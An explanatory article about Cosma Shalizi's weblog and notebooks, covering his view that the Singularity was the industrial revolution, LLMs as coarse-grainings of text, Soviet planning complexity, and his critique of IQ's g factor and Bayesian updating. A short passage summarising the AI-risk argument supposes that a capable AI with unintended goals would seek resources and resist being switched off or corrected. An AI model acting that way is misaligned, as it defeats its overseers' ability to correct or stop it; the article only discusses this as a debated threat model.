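# Three-Toed Sloth, Cosma Shalizi's weblog, and its doubts about the Singularity

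## What are Three-Toed Sloth and the notebooks?

Three-Toed Sloth is the weblog of Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University. It began in January 2003 and shares his personal website with the notebooks, a larger collection of reading lists and working notes that he has been editing since 1994. The notebooks cover more than 400 topics, according to *Cosma's Home Page*, including point processes, the Soviet Union and vampires.

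Most of this has nothing to do with artificial intelligence. But Shalizi has also used the site to argue that the Singularity already happened, as the industrial revolution, and that large language models are better understood as a way of retrieving and recombining what people have written than as minds. The Singularity usually means a predicted period of technological change so fast, usually because of superhuman AI, that nobody can foresee life after it. A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model of text, trained to predict the next piece of a sequence and then usually trained further for dialogue and other tasks. Predictions of a Singularity tend to start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong, did much to spread concern about where AGI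 might lead. Shalizi has also criticised the Bayesian reasoning they favour, which means attaching probabilities to hypotheses and revising them by a fixed rule as data arrive.

Shalizi came to statistics from physics, with a bachelor's degree from Berkeley in 1993 and a doctorate from the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 2001. According to his Carnegie Mellon biography, he arrived in Pittsburgh in 2005, after post-doctoral posts at the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Michigan. He is an associate professor of statistics with a joint appointment in machine learning, and his departmental page also lists him as an external professor at Santa Fe. The institute studies complex systems, such as economies and brains, in which many parts interact to produce behaviour that is hard to predict from any one of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile lists the prediction of stochastic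 processes among his research interests. These are sequences of random events in which the next may depend on those before it. The text an LLM produces is such a sequence, so his writing about chatbots is much closer to his research than his writing about the history of Inner Asia.

### The notebooks

In September 1994 Shalizi, then a twenty-year-old graduate student, wanted a program to pick out the most interesting posts on Usenet, the network of discussion groups that preceded web forums. He never wrote the program, but he wrote some keywords for it and began to expand them into little essays and reading lists, for reasons he could no longer recall when he wrote *30 Years of Notebooks* (2024). He had just learned HTML, so he put the document online as one enormous file. His records date this to 3 October 1994, though he says he may have settled on a plausible day afterwards. The few people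 who read it urged him to break it up, and on 13 March 1995 he gave each subject its own file, with the latest edits at the top, an arrangement he still uses. A redesign in 2004 added a search tool and news feeds, and in *What Good Are Notebooks?* (2004) he asked readers to accept the result in place of 432 weblog posts.

In *Frequently Asked Questions about the Notebooks*, Shalizi explains that the notebooks are primarily for his own use, a place to store references, puzzles, possible connections and, unavoidably, mistakes. Many are only placeholders, and he suggests the public library to readers who feel cheated by a nearly empty page. He has read the books he recommends cover to cover, with a few noted exceptions. Books under "to read" are ones he has not started or not finished, and he has long known that he will get to only a small fraction of them. A long bibliography in a notebook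 is therefore good evidence of his interests but not of what he has absorbed. Some notebooks have grown into papers, but many more that he intended to develop into papers never did.

It is risky to quote a notebook as what Shalizi thought in a particular year, because its date usually records the last edit. He keeps no old versions, so anyone who wants to compare drafts has to use the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. He started adding creation dates only in December 2024. In the index to the *Notebooks*, as it stood in early October 2026, the newest edits were from 6 October, to the entries on decision theory and on political decision-making. The entry on transformers, the kind of neural network inside most LLMs, was dated 2 October. "Potentially Runaway Technologies" was still dated 3 October 1994. Well over a hundred entries have the same timestamp, 21:17 on 21 April 2025,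 which looks like the result of a batch change to the files.

### The weblog

Each weblog post is dated and usually makes a single argument or complaint. When Shalizi adds to a post later, he tends to mark the addition as an update. The weblog's name comes from a family joke about how slowly he did everything as a boy, and its tagline is "Slow Takes from the Canopy". Recent posts open with an "attention conservation notice", a sentence or two of reasons not to read on. In the notice above his main essay on language models, from April 2025, he warns of "Almost 3900 words of self-promotion for an academic paper".

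The weblog used to be busy. In *Ten Years of Sloth* (2013) Shalizi counted 1,071 posts and 600,000 words, or about two posts a week for a decade, and he placed its best days between 2005 and 2010. He has since posted far less often. As of spring 2026, the archive for 2025 held nine entries, from a January essay on social media to *Unsolicited Opinions* (2025) in September. Three were book round-ups and one announced a course on the statistical principles of generative AI. By July 2026, when *Algal Programming Note* (2026) described the weblog as a "desultory instance of a moribund medium", he had posted at least nine entries that year.

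The essay on social media, *The Distortion Is Inherent in the Signal* (2025), is a fair sample of how he argues. The political scientist Henry Farrell, a friend and long-time co-author, had written that social media does its real harm by warping people's picture of what the public thinks and wants, more than by spreading lies. Farrell pointed to the algorithms that select what people see, and to the recent conduct of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Shalizi agrees about the harm but thinks it would arise without the owners' help. A small minority of users write a very large share of the posts, and a small minority have a very large share of the followers. Let X be the number of posts a user makes in a week and Y the number of followers, so that Z = XY is roughly the number of times people see that user's posts. Suppose X and Y are independent and both have power-law tails, meaning that the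 share of users above some high level x falls off like x^(−α) for posts and x^(−β) for followers. Then Z also has a power-law tail, and its exponent is the smaller of α and β, because log Z = log X + log Y, both terms in the sum have exponential tails, and the slower decay dominates. Among the most visible users, attention is therefore as unequally distributed as posts or followers, whichever is more unequal.

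Shalizi adds the premise that people who write a great deal tend to have unusual preoccupations. Everyone's feed will then fill with the concerns of a few odd people even if nobody manipulates it. He thinks that mailing lists with automated sign-on, a technology of the 1980s, would have been enough to produce the effect. The mathematics holds, but two of the premises are closer to hunches. Shalizi had no figures on whether prolific users also have more followers, and he gives none for the oddness of prolific writers, among whom he includes himself.

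### Books to Read While the Algae Grow in Your Fur

The most regular feature of the weblog is a series of book notes under this title, with each instalment covering a month's reading. Shalizi begins by declaring that he has no taste, and usually lists the subjects he is about to discuss without, he says, any qualifications. Thrillers and fantasy novels, which he calls "mind candy", appear alongside textbooks and works of social science. In the instalment for October 2005, many books got one line or only a listing; G. M. Trevelyan's *Garibaldi and the Thousand* got "Intelligent and inspiring hero-worship." The notes grew longer, and by September 2012 some no longer fit in the monthly post. *Book-Chat* (2012) pointed readers to five that averaged more than 2,000 words each.

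The instalments still cover a wide range of subjects. The one for March 2026 covers two novels, one of them about a far future in which evolved rats think of themselves as *Homo sapiens*. A year earlier, Shalizi spent several paragraphs, with equations, explaining how to count combinatorial objects with generating functions, drawing on a textbook that had taken him a year to work through with pencil and paper. The instalments also appear out of order. The latest month for which one can be traced is June 2026, but the most recently posted instalment is for May 2024. He left it almost finished for two years, then posted it on 9 July 2026 to put off half a dozen research projects. He gives the same excuse in the instalments for July 2025 and October 2025.

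Several of the longer reviews are about how institutions handle information. In March 2025 Shalizi reviewed *Information and Organizations* by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, whose thesis is that organisations grow towards sources of news about the uncertainties that most affect them, and then react to that news on a suitable time-scale. Shalizi credits Stinchcombe with asking how particular people inside the firm come to feel a need and whether they can act on it, since arguments of this type often stop at the claim that the organisation has the need. He calls the book by far the best thing he has seen in sociology on social structures as information-processing systems. Two weeks later he published the essay on language models, which relies heavily on the likeness between an organisation and a computer program.

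The April 2026 instalment reviews *Underground Empire*, by Farrell and the political scientist Abraham Newman. The book describes how the United States came to control the chokepoints of world finance and communication without anyone planning it. America was already the economic and technological leader, so it was cheaper to route connections through it, and once those existed, it was cheaper still to route the next ones the same way. After the attacks of 2001, the American government, pursuing its War on Terror, noticed that it could cut adversaries off from these networks, or credibly threaten to. It has done so freely since, provoking other countries to respond. Shalizi calls it a great book and says outright that he cannot be objective about a friend's work. He had long ago promised himself never to review anything he had not finished, and he only read the last chapter, on putting such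 powers to good use, three years after the book came out.

### Politics and temper

Shalizi is openly on the left. The June 2026 instalment reviews *The Blueprint*, in which Mike Beggs, Ben Burgis and Bhaskar Sunkara make a case for market socialism. Firms would still trade at whatever prices they could negotiate, and could still go bankrupt, but their workers would own them, vote on who runs them and share the profits. Competing public banks would replace the stock market. Shalizi takes it for granted that some form of socialism is desirable and that only the market kind could work well, and he thinks this is the best case for it since the economist Alec Nove's in the 1980s. He also raises some problems, though he considers none of them fatal. He asks whether the janitors at a chemical engineering firm should be voting members of it or form their own firm, where more competition would mean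 thinner margins. Public bankers might do their work badly for lack of reward, or become a rich and influential class, or both. A charity that outgrows its volunteers could not simply hire a clerk, since the scheme has no place for ordinary employees. Shalizi discloses that one of the book's three writers sent him an advance copy and that he wrote a blurb for it.

He is harder on the Marxist tradition, which he faults for bad forecasting. In an April 2025 review of Anthony Brewer's survey of Marxist theories of imperialism, he complained that Marx's successors had spent much of their time explaining why things that had visibly happened were impossible and why things that had not happened were inevitable.

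Shalizi admitted in the 2013 anniversary post that he is most comfortable with "critique, debunking, sarcasm", and that his efforts at praise do not convince even him. The category *Anticontrarianism* collects attacks on writers who make a show of contradicting accepted opinion, including "In Which I Demand That *Slate* Refund My Subscription". *Modest Proposals*, a category named after Swift's essay, contains the 2010 essay on the Singularity and a statement from the editors of an imaginary journal of evidence-based haruspicy (reading the future in entrails). Science fiction appears throughout, as reading matter and as a source of examples.

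### Readers

Links and other traces left by readers show who some of them are, but not how many people read the site. Under some posts Shalizi lists by hand the other sites that have linked to them. A post of October 2005, on what the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling described as a wealthy mathematician's self-published cosmology, has fifteen such links, including ones from Sterling, the academic group weblog Crooked Timber and the magazine site Three Quarks Daily. The Berkeley economist Brad DeLong linked to the anniversary post in 2013 and to the announcement of the course on generative AI in 2025. Shalizi has also written for Crooked Timber, on democracy and on the novels of Ken MacLeod. When he advertised the Santa Fe Institute's summer school in December 2010, he addressed the graduate students and post-docs who read the weblog. In March 2026 he gave a talk on generative AI at New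 York University and considered turning it into a post, but the computer scientist Ben Recht wrote up the argument first, as Shalizi cheerfully reported in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026). At least one other researcher keeps public notebooks on statistics and many other subjects, and credits Shalizi with the idea.

These people are mostly academics and writers with their own websites, partly because the evidence comes from links, which readers without a website have nowhere to post. When Shalizi urged his readers to read Farrell in January 2025, he added in brackets, "Assuming I still have any readers."

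## Why does Shalizi say the Singularity has already happened?

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a post of barely a page from November 2010, Shalizi claims that the Singularity has already happened. He says that it is usually called the industrial revolution or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the close of 1918. He called this a semi-crank pet notion that he had held for years, and Felix Gilman's novel *The Half-Made World* had reminded him of it. The title borrows a term from physics, where the past light-cone of an event contains everything that could have influenced it. Shalizi lists six things that people expect of a Singularity and says that each has happened. He gives almost no examples, but they are easy to find.

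He begins with technology that grows exponentially, yet so unpredictably that even geniuses cannot extrapolate it. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that if Britain's coal consumption kept growing at its current rate, it would reach about 2,600 million tons a year in 1961. Jevons concluded that more expensive coal would soon curb the country's industrial growth, and he thought petroleum was too scarce to matter. British coal output peaked in 1913 at under 300 million tons, but the economy kept growing, with oil fueling much of the growth.

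The next item is a disorienting transformation of human life, including ecology, mentality and social organisation. By the census of 1851, about half the people of England and Wales lived in towns. Around Manchester, where soot blackened the trees, a dark form of the peppered moth almost entirely replaced the pale one within fifty years. DeLong writes that even in the oldest professions, our ancestors would hardly recognise the pattern and rhythm of work today. Another item is the annihilation of space and time. News took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by steamship. After engineers completed a lasting telegraph cable in 1866, it took minutes. The list also includes people embracing the fusion of humanity with machines, and some did so with enthusiasm. Around 1910, the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti looked forward to the identification of man with the motor.

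The last two items matter most to Shalizi's later work. One is the creation of vast, inhuman systems for processing information, meaning the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public or private. For the 1890 American census, for example, clerks punched a card for each of some 63 million people, and Herman Hollerith's electrical machines counted the holes. The other is the drive of such systems to absorb more and more of the world. European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and nearly all of it by 1914.

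The list does not require the change to be fast by the standard of a single life, or require anything more intelligent than a person, though both are central to what most people mean by the Singularity. On the second point, Shalizi answers that markets and bureaucracies already fill the role that science fiction gives to superhuman minds. He writes that they calculate ceaselessly but are not intelligent as we experience intelligence, and that words like "agenda" and "purpose" would make them sound too much like people.

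*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to explain how a market can calculate in this way. A firm that makes car batteries needs to know what lithium costs but not how anyone mines it, and carmakers need to know only the price of the batteries. Prices summarise knowledge that no single person holds. A market can also expand without anyone intending it to. If a mill cuts its costs by buying cotton from farther away, its rivals must do the same or close, and the market then reaches farther.

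Shalizi gives no reason for choosing 1918. Historians generally use "the long nineteenth century" for the years from the French Revolution to the First World War, so he may mean that everything on his list was in place by the time the war ended. DeLong instead divides the same history into a stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and a stage from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns of later life. The year 1918 falls only a third of the way through the second stage.

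Shalizi has since dropped the end date of 1918. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Farrell write that the Singularity began two centuries ago and that AI is another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". This is easier to defend than the 2010 claim but less reassuring, because if the Singularity is still going on, its most drastic stage could be yet to come.

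### Shoggoths and grain grades

Farrell and Shalizi (2023) first applied the idea to language models in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, published in *The Economist* in June 2023. The article starts from a cartoon, then popular among people who work on AI, of a shoggoth behind a human mask with a smiley face attached. Shoggoths are shapeless servants in a horror novel by H. P. Lovecraft who rebel against their makers. In a longer version of the piece, Farrell explains that the mask stands for the training that makes a raw model sound like a person, and the smiley face for the further training that discourages offensive or dangerous answers. Among rationalists, the joke is also a warning that the servants may rebel again.

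Farrell and Shalizi keep the comparison of LLMs to monsters but draw a different lesson from it. An LLM condenses an enormous mass of human writing into something people can use, much as a market condenses what people know about supply into prices. In Three-Toed Sloth's *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi calls LLMs recent and still minor members of a family of monsters that includes the market system, the corporation and the state, even the democratic state. He adds that the older monsters, unlike LLMs, run on human beings as well as consuming what human beings produce. Farrell nevertheless concludes that machine learning systems will rise up against us no more and no less than markets and bureaucracies already have. The comparison is weakest here, because a trained model can run on just computers and electricity after people stop trading and markets stop.

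The 2026 essay replaces the monsters with a more exact idea, the coarse-graining, which is a summary of something complex that keeps some details and discards the rest. Macaques keep track of which animal would beat which in a fight without remembering every encounter, and a census or a price serves a similar purpose for millions of strangers. The Knight essay treats an LLM as a coarse-graining of its training text and asks what information it loses and who gains from the loss, as one should ask of any such summary.

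Its best example comes from the historian William Cronon's account of nineteenth-century Chicago. Buyers on a national market needed to know what they were getting without inspecting every load, so the trade sorted grain into a few broad grades. Suppose the top grade required a bushel to weigh at least 58 pounds. A farmer whose wheat weighed 60 pounds got the same price as one whose wheat only just qualified, and a farmer whose wheat weighed 56 pounds got the price of the grade below. The owner of a grain elevator could buy both, mix them in equal parts and sell the whole lot as top grade. The grades helped everyone to trade, but they hid a difference that only the elevator owners could exploit. Farmers felt they were being robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical.

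Farrell and Shalizi expect similar trouble when governments hand administrative work to AI, and they are responding to people who are more hopeful. In 2025 Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier described a single vast AGI system that might carry out all of a bureaucracy's tasks quickly and dispassionately, though they also warned of dangers to liberty. On the more hopeful view, the trouble with bureaucracy is that orders get distorted on their way down, and machines would carry them out exactly.

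The Knight essay replies that carrying out orders is only part of the work. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed, and nobody had told it how much of one to give up for the other. Officials at every level face such choices. Optimisation cannot settle them, because it has to be given a single quantity to maximise. Statistical models also improve their average performance by doing worse in rare cases, whereas an official who meets an odd case can use it to rethink how a rule should apply. And if senior officials rely on an LLM's reports, their subordinates will learn to write for the LLM, just as Chinese provincial officials have learned to manipulate growth figures. Farrell and Shalizi do expect some gains from LLMs, which could translate between the jargons of the American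 armed services, or connect paperwork in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida.

The argument about conflicting aims shows that administration would still involve politics if AI were used, but not that human beings must do the compromising. Officials have no agreed scale for weighing relief against stimulus either. They argue and settle for something tolerable, and an AI system that did this equally well could replace them. Farrell and Shalizi think that no plausible descendant of current AI will manage it, but that is a forecast about the technology and does not follow from the existence of trade-offs.

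### The cost of planning an economy

Shalizi had already encountered the problem of conflicting aims in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He wrote it for a Crooked Timber seminar on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the Soviet mathematicians and economists who hoped to run an economy by computer. One of its characters is Leonid Kantorovich, who invented linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when both the goal and the constraints are weighted sums. Let y list how much of each good to produce, v the value of a unit of each good, x the available resources, and C how much of each resource a unit of each good uses. The planners want the y that maximizes v · y while Cy ≤ x.

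The best guarantee for the fastest methods that Shalizi knew of, called interior-point methods, is a number of arithmetic steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of variables, m the number of constraints and ε the error that the planners will accept. If m grows in step with n, the time grows like n^3.5. Setting only the prices and leaving firms to do the rest, as Kantorovich's circle proposes in the novel, is no easier as far as anyone knows, since finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan.

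The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983. Shalizi reckoned that a good program on a desktop machine could handle that many variables in a few minutes, and generously reduced this to one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan must treat the two as different goods. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion variables. A problem 1,000 times larger takes 1,000^3.5, or about 3.2 × 10^10, times as long to solve. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so computing the plan would take about a thousand years.

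These figures are right, and so is Shalizi's estimate that cancelling the increase would take 35 doublings of computing speed, or about half a century at eighteen months each. But that would cut the time for a plan from a thousand years to one second. Cutting it to one year would take only ten doublings, or fifteen years.

A reader called ajay, commenting on the Crooked Timber copy of *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, pointed out that a supercomputer might finish the thousand-year job in a week. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, answered that running many processors in parallel helps only when the constraints have a special structure, which he saw no reason to expect in an economy. Another reader, JW Mason, objected that everything in the post about intractability applied equally to capitalism. Shalizi had already granted that markets do not find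 the optimum either, but he thought they get by with many separate calculations that largely ignore one another.

Other readers said that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already solved the problem. In his 1990 paper *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Cockshott starts from the fact that most products need only a hundred or so direct inputs, so nearly all the entries in a table of every product against every other would be zero. His program stores only the inputs that matter. It then moves stocks of materials and equipment from industries ahead of their targets to industries that are behind, and repeats until the gains become small. He estimated that the running time grows on the order of N log N for N products, and that an economy with a million products would take 10 to 100 billion steps.

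Shalizi replied that Cockshott had only shown how to add up the resources for a plan already chosen. That is a little unfair, since Cockshott's program does work within limited stocks. But it takes the desired output as given, and it assumes that one industry makes each product, from inputs in fixed proportions. Kantorovich's problem was hard because there are many ways to make most things, and the best one depends on what else needs the same inputs.

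Faster solvers have weakened the argument more than Cockshott did. Interior-point methods do struggle at this scale, mostly because they need so much memory. Zhou (2026), in *HiPDLP*, lists a problem with 1.1 billion variables on which the commercial solver Gurobi ran out of memory. Newer "first-order" methods take many steps that each need little computation, not much more than multiplying a matrix by a vector. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tested one such solver on eleven very large problems, and on a single machine it got within 1% of the optimum on eight of them in under six days. Shalizi had ruled out approximation as a solution because allowing a larger error, ε, saves an interior-point method very little time, but first-order methods benefit much more from accepting an approximate answer.

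Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, spread the work over many graphics chips. They solved the largest of the same eleven problems, which has 1.2 billion variables, in 9.9 minutes on eight chips. The earlier solver had needed 21 hours on different hardware. The largest problem they solved has 13.6 billion variables, more than the problem Shalizi expected to take a thousand years has.

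That is still well short of a plan for the Soviet Union. The 13.6-billion-variable problem has about 41 billion nonzero entries in its constraints, or three per variable. With a hundred inputs per product, as Cockshott assumed, 12 billion goods would need 1.2 trillion entries, about thirty times as many. Real production also has fixed costs, such as the crew and fuel for a flight that may leave half empty, and a problem that includes them is no longer a linear program. Even so, a thousand years is no longer a sensible estimate for a linear program of the size Shalizi described. He had allowed for such progress, writing in his reply to critics that the difficulties were "about scale, not principle".

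The other half of his argument still holds, because it concerns what to put in v. Somebody must decide how many towels to give up for another nappy, and make the same choice for every pair of goods in every place. Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions of the output in advance, but somebody must choose those too. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in the details, which involve the same conflicts of values. A dictator knows no better than anyone else how many nappies are right for Smolensk. A firm avoids the problem because it can count its profit in money. A market settles these trade-offs for a whole economy, but it gives most weight to the wishes of the rich, which Shalizi finds repulsive.

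One reader, Jed Harris, suggested giving everyone the same income and letting their spending set the values. This is the most promising answer. It brings back a market in consumer goods, but Shalizi has never objected to such a market among people with roughly equal incomes. Better computers do not help with choosing the values. Dapprich and Greenwood argue in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that better computers make planning more feasible, against Austrian-school economists who think they make no difference. In a simulation in Fernández Salguero's *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a planner beat two kinds of market in all fifteen test economies. Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. The program also came with a list of eleven kinds of loss for judging the results, whereas real planners would have to get a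 whole country to agree on such a list.

### Is AI risk a millenarian belief?

Shalizi has a harsher explanation for why people still expect a Singularity. He regards the rationalists' concern with AI risk as a millenarian movement, whose members expect an upheaval that will soon destroy the world or perfect it, and he thinks they mistake "always increasing" for "going to infinity". The Knight essay uses similar language. It traces current debates to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described a Singularity that would end with humanity either eliminated or living like gods, and it criticizes the endless disputes over the timing of a "countdown to infinity".

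Shalizi describes the mistake of inferring a Singularity from improvement alone, and three simple kinds of growth show why it is a mistake. The function 1 − e^(−t) grows in proportion to the room that remains (dx/dt = 1 − x), so it rises forever but never reaches 1, and by t = 5 it has covered more than 99% of the distance from 0. The function 1/(T − t) grows in proportion to the square of its current value (dx/dt = x²), so it increases without limit as t approaches T and has a true singularity on a definite date. Ordinary exponential growth (dx/dt = x) eventually passes every limit, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite. A run of steadily better AI systems is compatible with all three. But a ceiling is reassuring only if it is low, because AI that levelled off far above human ability would change the world as thoroughly as AI that never levelled off.

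History may also weaken Shalizi's argument. The economist Robin Hanson divides the past into growth modes, each much faster than the one before. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years or so under farming, and about every fifteen years under industry. Another proportional jump would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson's method cannot show that AI will cause a third. But if the industrial revolution was a Singularity, then Singularities can happen, so it is an odd reason not to expect another.

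A movement's resemblance to a religion does not refute its arguments either. People can come to a true belief for bad reasons, and some prophets of doom have had good evidence. But the resemblance is a fair reason to discount the confidence believers draw from one another and to check their arguments independently.

The main argument for AI risk does not depend on infinity or on a date. Developers are trying to build systems that outperform people at most kinds of work, including AI research. Training rewards good behaviour, but it does not let developers reliably control what a system will pursue in new situations. A system with almost any long-term goal would be more likely to achieve it if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. A capable enough system with unintended goals might therefore resist correction and succeed.

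Shalizi disputes one step of this, since he denies that LLMs have goals of their own. His historical argument doesn't address the other steps, and the Knight essay openly declines to test accounts centred on AGI against its own. The 2010 post even partly supports the other side. In it, Shalizi describes systems that spread across the world and treated people like straw dogs, the ritual figures that worshippers in ancient China threw away after the ceremony. He insists that those systems had no intelligence or purpose at all.

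## What do the statistical essays say about general intelligence and Bayesian reasoning?

Between 2007 and 2010, Shalizi criticised two habits common in forecasts of superhuman AI, though he did so in essays and papers about IQ tests and statistical practice rather than AI. Such forecasts often treat intelligence as a single quantity, and suppose that a machine could have more of it than any person. Rationalists also tend to state these forecasts as probabilities and revise them by Bayes's rule.

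People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single underlying ability, which he called g, explains this. A mark in English would be g plus a talent specific to English plus some luck. If so, marks in English and mathematics should show no correlation among pupils with the same g. Spearman's data roughly fit this prediction, but larger and more varied data did not. Psychologists responded by adding further factors and keeping g as the largest.

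Psychologists extract g, the proposed general factor of intelligence, by factor analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums of them. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi argues that the technique is good for summarising data but useless for discovering causes. One of his teaching examples reduces ten measurements of cars to two factors that together describe 83% of the variation. The first is roughly size, since bigger cars weigh more, cost more and burn more fuel. This factor is a useful summary, but it doesn't correspond to any part of the car.

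### Why a general factor always appears

If every test correlates positively with every other, then by the Perron-Frobenius theorem the table of correlations has a unique largest eigenvalue, and the entries of the matching eigenvector are all positive. So one factor always describes more of the variance than any other, and every test has a positive weight, or "loading", on it. A psychologist who finds such a factor learns only that the scores tend to rise and fall together.

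The theorem does not determine how much of the variance this factor will describe. To find a typical share, Shalizi had a computer pick the correlations among five imaginary tests at random between 0 and 1, reject impossible combinations, and generate scores for 1,000 imaginary people. One factor described 56% of the variance. When he dropped the test that fitted worst, as a test designer might, the share rose to 68%. Across a thousand new sets of random correlations, it averaged 47%, whereas g typically describes about a third of the variance in real intelligence tests.

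The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1914 that correlations among real people's test scores need not have a common cause. In his model, each person has a great many independent abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally variable abilities, and a test score is the sum of the 300 that the test happens to use. Two tests will share about 300 × 300/1,000 = 90 abilities. Only those 90 contribute to the covariance of the two scores, while all 300 contribute to the variance of each, so the correlation is 90/300 = 0.3. For ten such tests, the first principal component (the weighted sum that captures the most variance) has a share of

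(1 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 37%,

and each of the other nine has about 7%. This looks like one general ability and some scatter. But the expected number of abilities that all ten tests use is 1,000 × 0.3^10, or about 0.006, so there is almost certainly no ability common to them all.

Shalizi's own version had eleven tests, like a widely used adult IQ battery, and 2,766 abilities, only three of which were used in every test. In one run, a single factor described 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that one factor was enough (p = 0.709). The average share over a thousand runs was 29%. He does not offer the model as a serious account of the mind. Its biggest fault, he says, is that its results fit a single factor too well, since real intelligence tests fail the same statistical test.

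Evidence that g is heritable would not show that it is real either. If each of Thomson's abilities is partly genetic, any weighted sum of them is too. Even a meaningless sum, such as a person's height plus their blood triglycerides, is partly genetic.

### Replies and rival accounts

The best-known rebuttal is *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, in which a blogger using the name Dalliard accuses Shalizi of misstating key facts and omitting the best evidence for g. Shalizi writes that almost any set of mental tests will correlate positively, but also that the correlations are positive because psychologists design tests that way. Critics often object, rightly, that the second statement understates a real discovery. Several psychologists looked hard for mental abilities that were unrelated to one another and failed to find any. Spearman thought Thomson's arguments were contrived, according to Tredoux's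 *A Gaggle of Gs* (2025), but even a contrived counterexample refutes the claim that only a general ability could produce these correlations.

Defenders of g also cite its predictive power. In 2007, Ian Deary and colleagues reported that among more than 70,000 English children, a general factor in tests at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in national examinations at 16. Shalizi grants for the sake of argument that IQ predicts grades and salaries. But he guesses that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would predict success in life even better, and nobody would think that score measured a single cause.

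The stability of g across different tests is more impressive, but Thomson's model produces it too. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues found that the general factors from three different batteries, taken by the same adults, correlated at 0.99 or more. If g were an accident of which tests a psychologist chose, it should have changed with the tests. In the example with 1,000 abilities, however, the total scores on two separate sets of ten tests would correlate at 0.81, because both sample the same pool, and the usual correction for the limited number of tests would raise that to 1. Each total would also correlate at 0.90 with the sum of all 1,000 abilities. A g score could therefore be a good measure of how well a person's many abilities work on average, even if g is not an ability itself.

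Other, more realistic theories also do without a general ability. In the mutualism theory, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, separate abilities help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. In simulations, children's abilities become positively correlated even if they start out independent. Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model. Each test uses many processes, but most tests share some of those for attention and working memory, so a weakness in these lowers a person's scores even when their specialised skills are good.

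Correlations alone cannot distinguish Thomson's model from a model with a few factors. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a notebook he last edited in July 2025, Shalizi suggests that the geometry of the scores might. If there are fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores must lie on a flat surface within the space of possible scores, but he sees no such restriction if there are more abilities than tests. Random error would push actual scores off any such surface, and he has not worked out how to test for it.

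Shalizi compares using factor analysis to find causes with telling the time from a stopped watch. It may be twelve o'clock when the watch shows twelve, but the watch is no evidence of it. His argument shows that factor analysis has not proved that a general ability, g, causes the scores. He says plainly that such an ability might exist, although the word "myth" in the title suggests a stronger claim. He gives separate and much briefer reasons for doubting that g exists. Brain injuries and conditions such as Williams syndrome reveal patterns of intact and damaged abilities that factor analysis never predicted. These patterns are good evidence for specialised parts of the mind, but they do not rule out an important shared process, and Shalizi notes that g has some correlation with working memory.

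### One score for many AI benchmarks

Shalizi was writing about people, but the same algebra applies to AI systems. Since 2025 the research group Epoch AI has combined many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. It assumes that model m will score about

σ(α(C − D))

on benchmark b, where C is the model's one capability number, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The fit is good because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. It could be just as good if a model had thousands of separate skills and each benchmark sampled some of them.

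AI models' test scores have common causes outside the models. Over time, developers have used more computing power, better data and better training methods, all of which raise scores on nearly every test. Shalizi makes a similar point about children in a footnote. Three separate talents could be correlated because nutrition, illness and schooling affect them all, and the top factor would then measure the quality of a child's surroundings.

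The strength of the general factor also depends on which models are compared. In Shalizi's random data, the correlation between two tests fell from 0.241 to 0.017 when he kept only the people who scored above 120 on one of them. Models released over several years will likewise show a stronger general factor than the leading models of a single month. In late 2025, Epoch found a second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics.

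A single index is still useful for tracking progress and guessing how a model will do on another benchmark of a familiar kind, but only tests on unfamiliar work can show whether the model's abilities carry over to it. None of this makes AGI less likely, because a system with ten thousand unrelated skills could match people on as many tasks as a system with one general ability.

### Updating when every hypothesis is false

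Shalizi files his posts about Bayesianism under *Bayes, anti-Bayes*, with the description "A hobby-horse". He accepts the arithmetic. A Bayesian begins with the odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities of the observed data under each. Shalizi objects that this compares only the hypotheses the Bayesian has listed.

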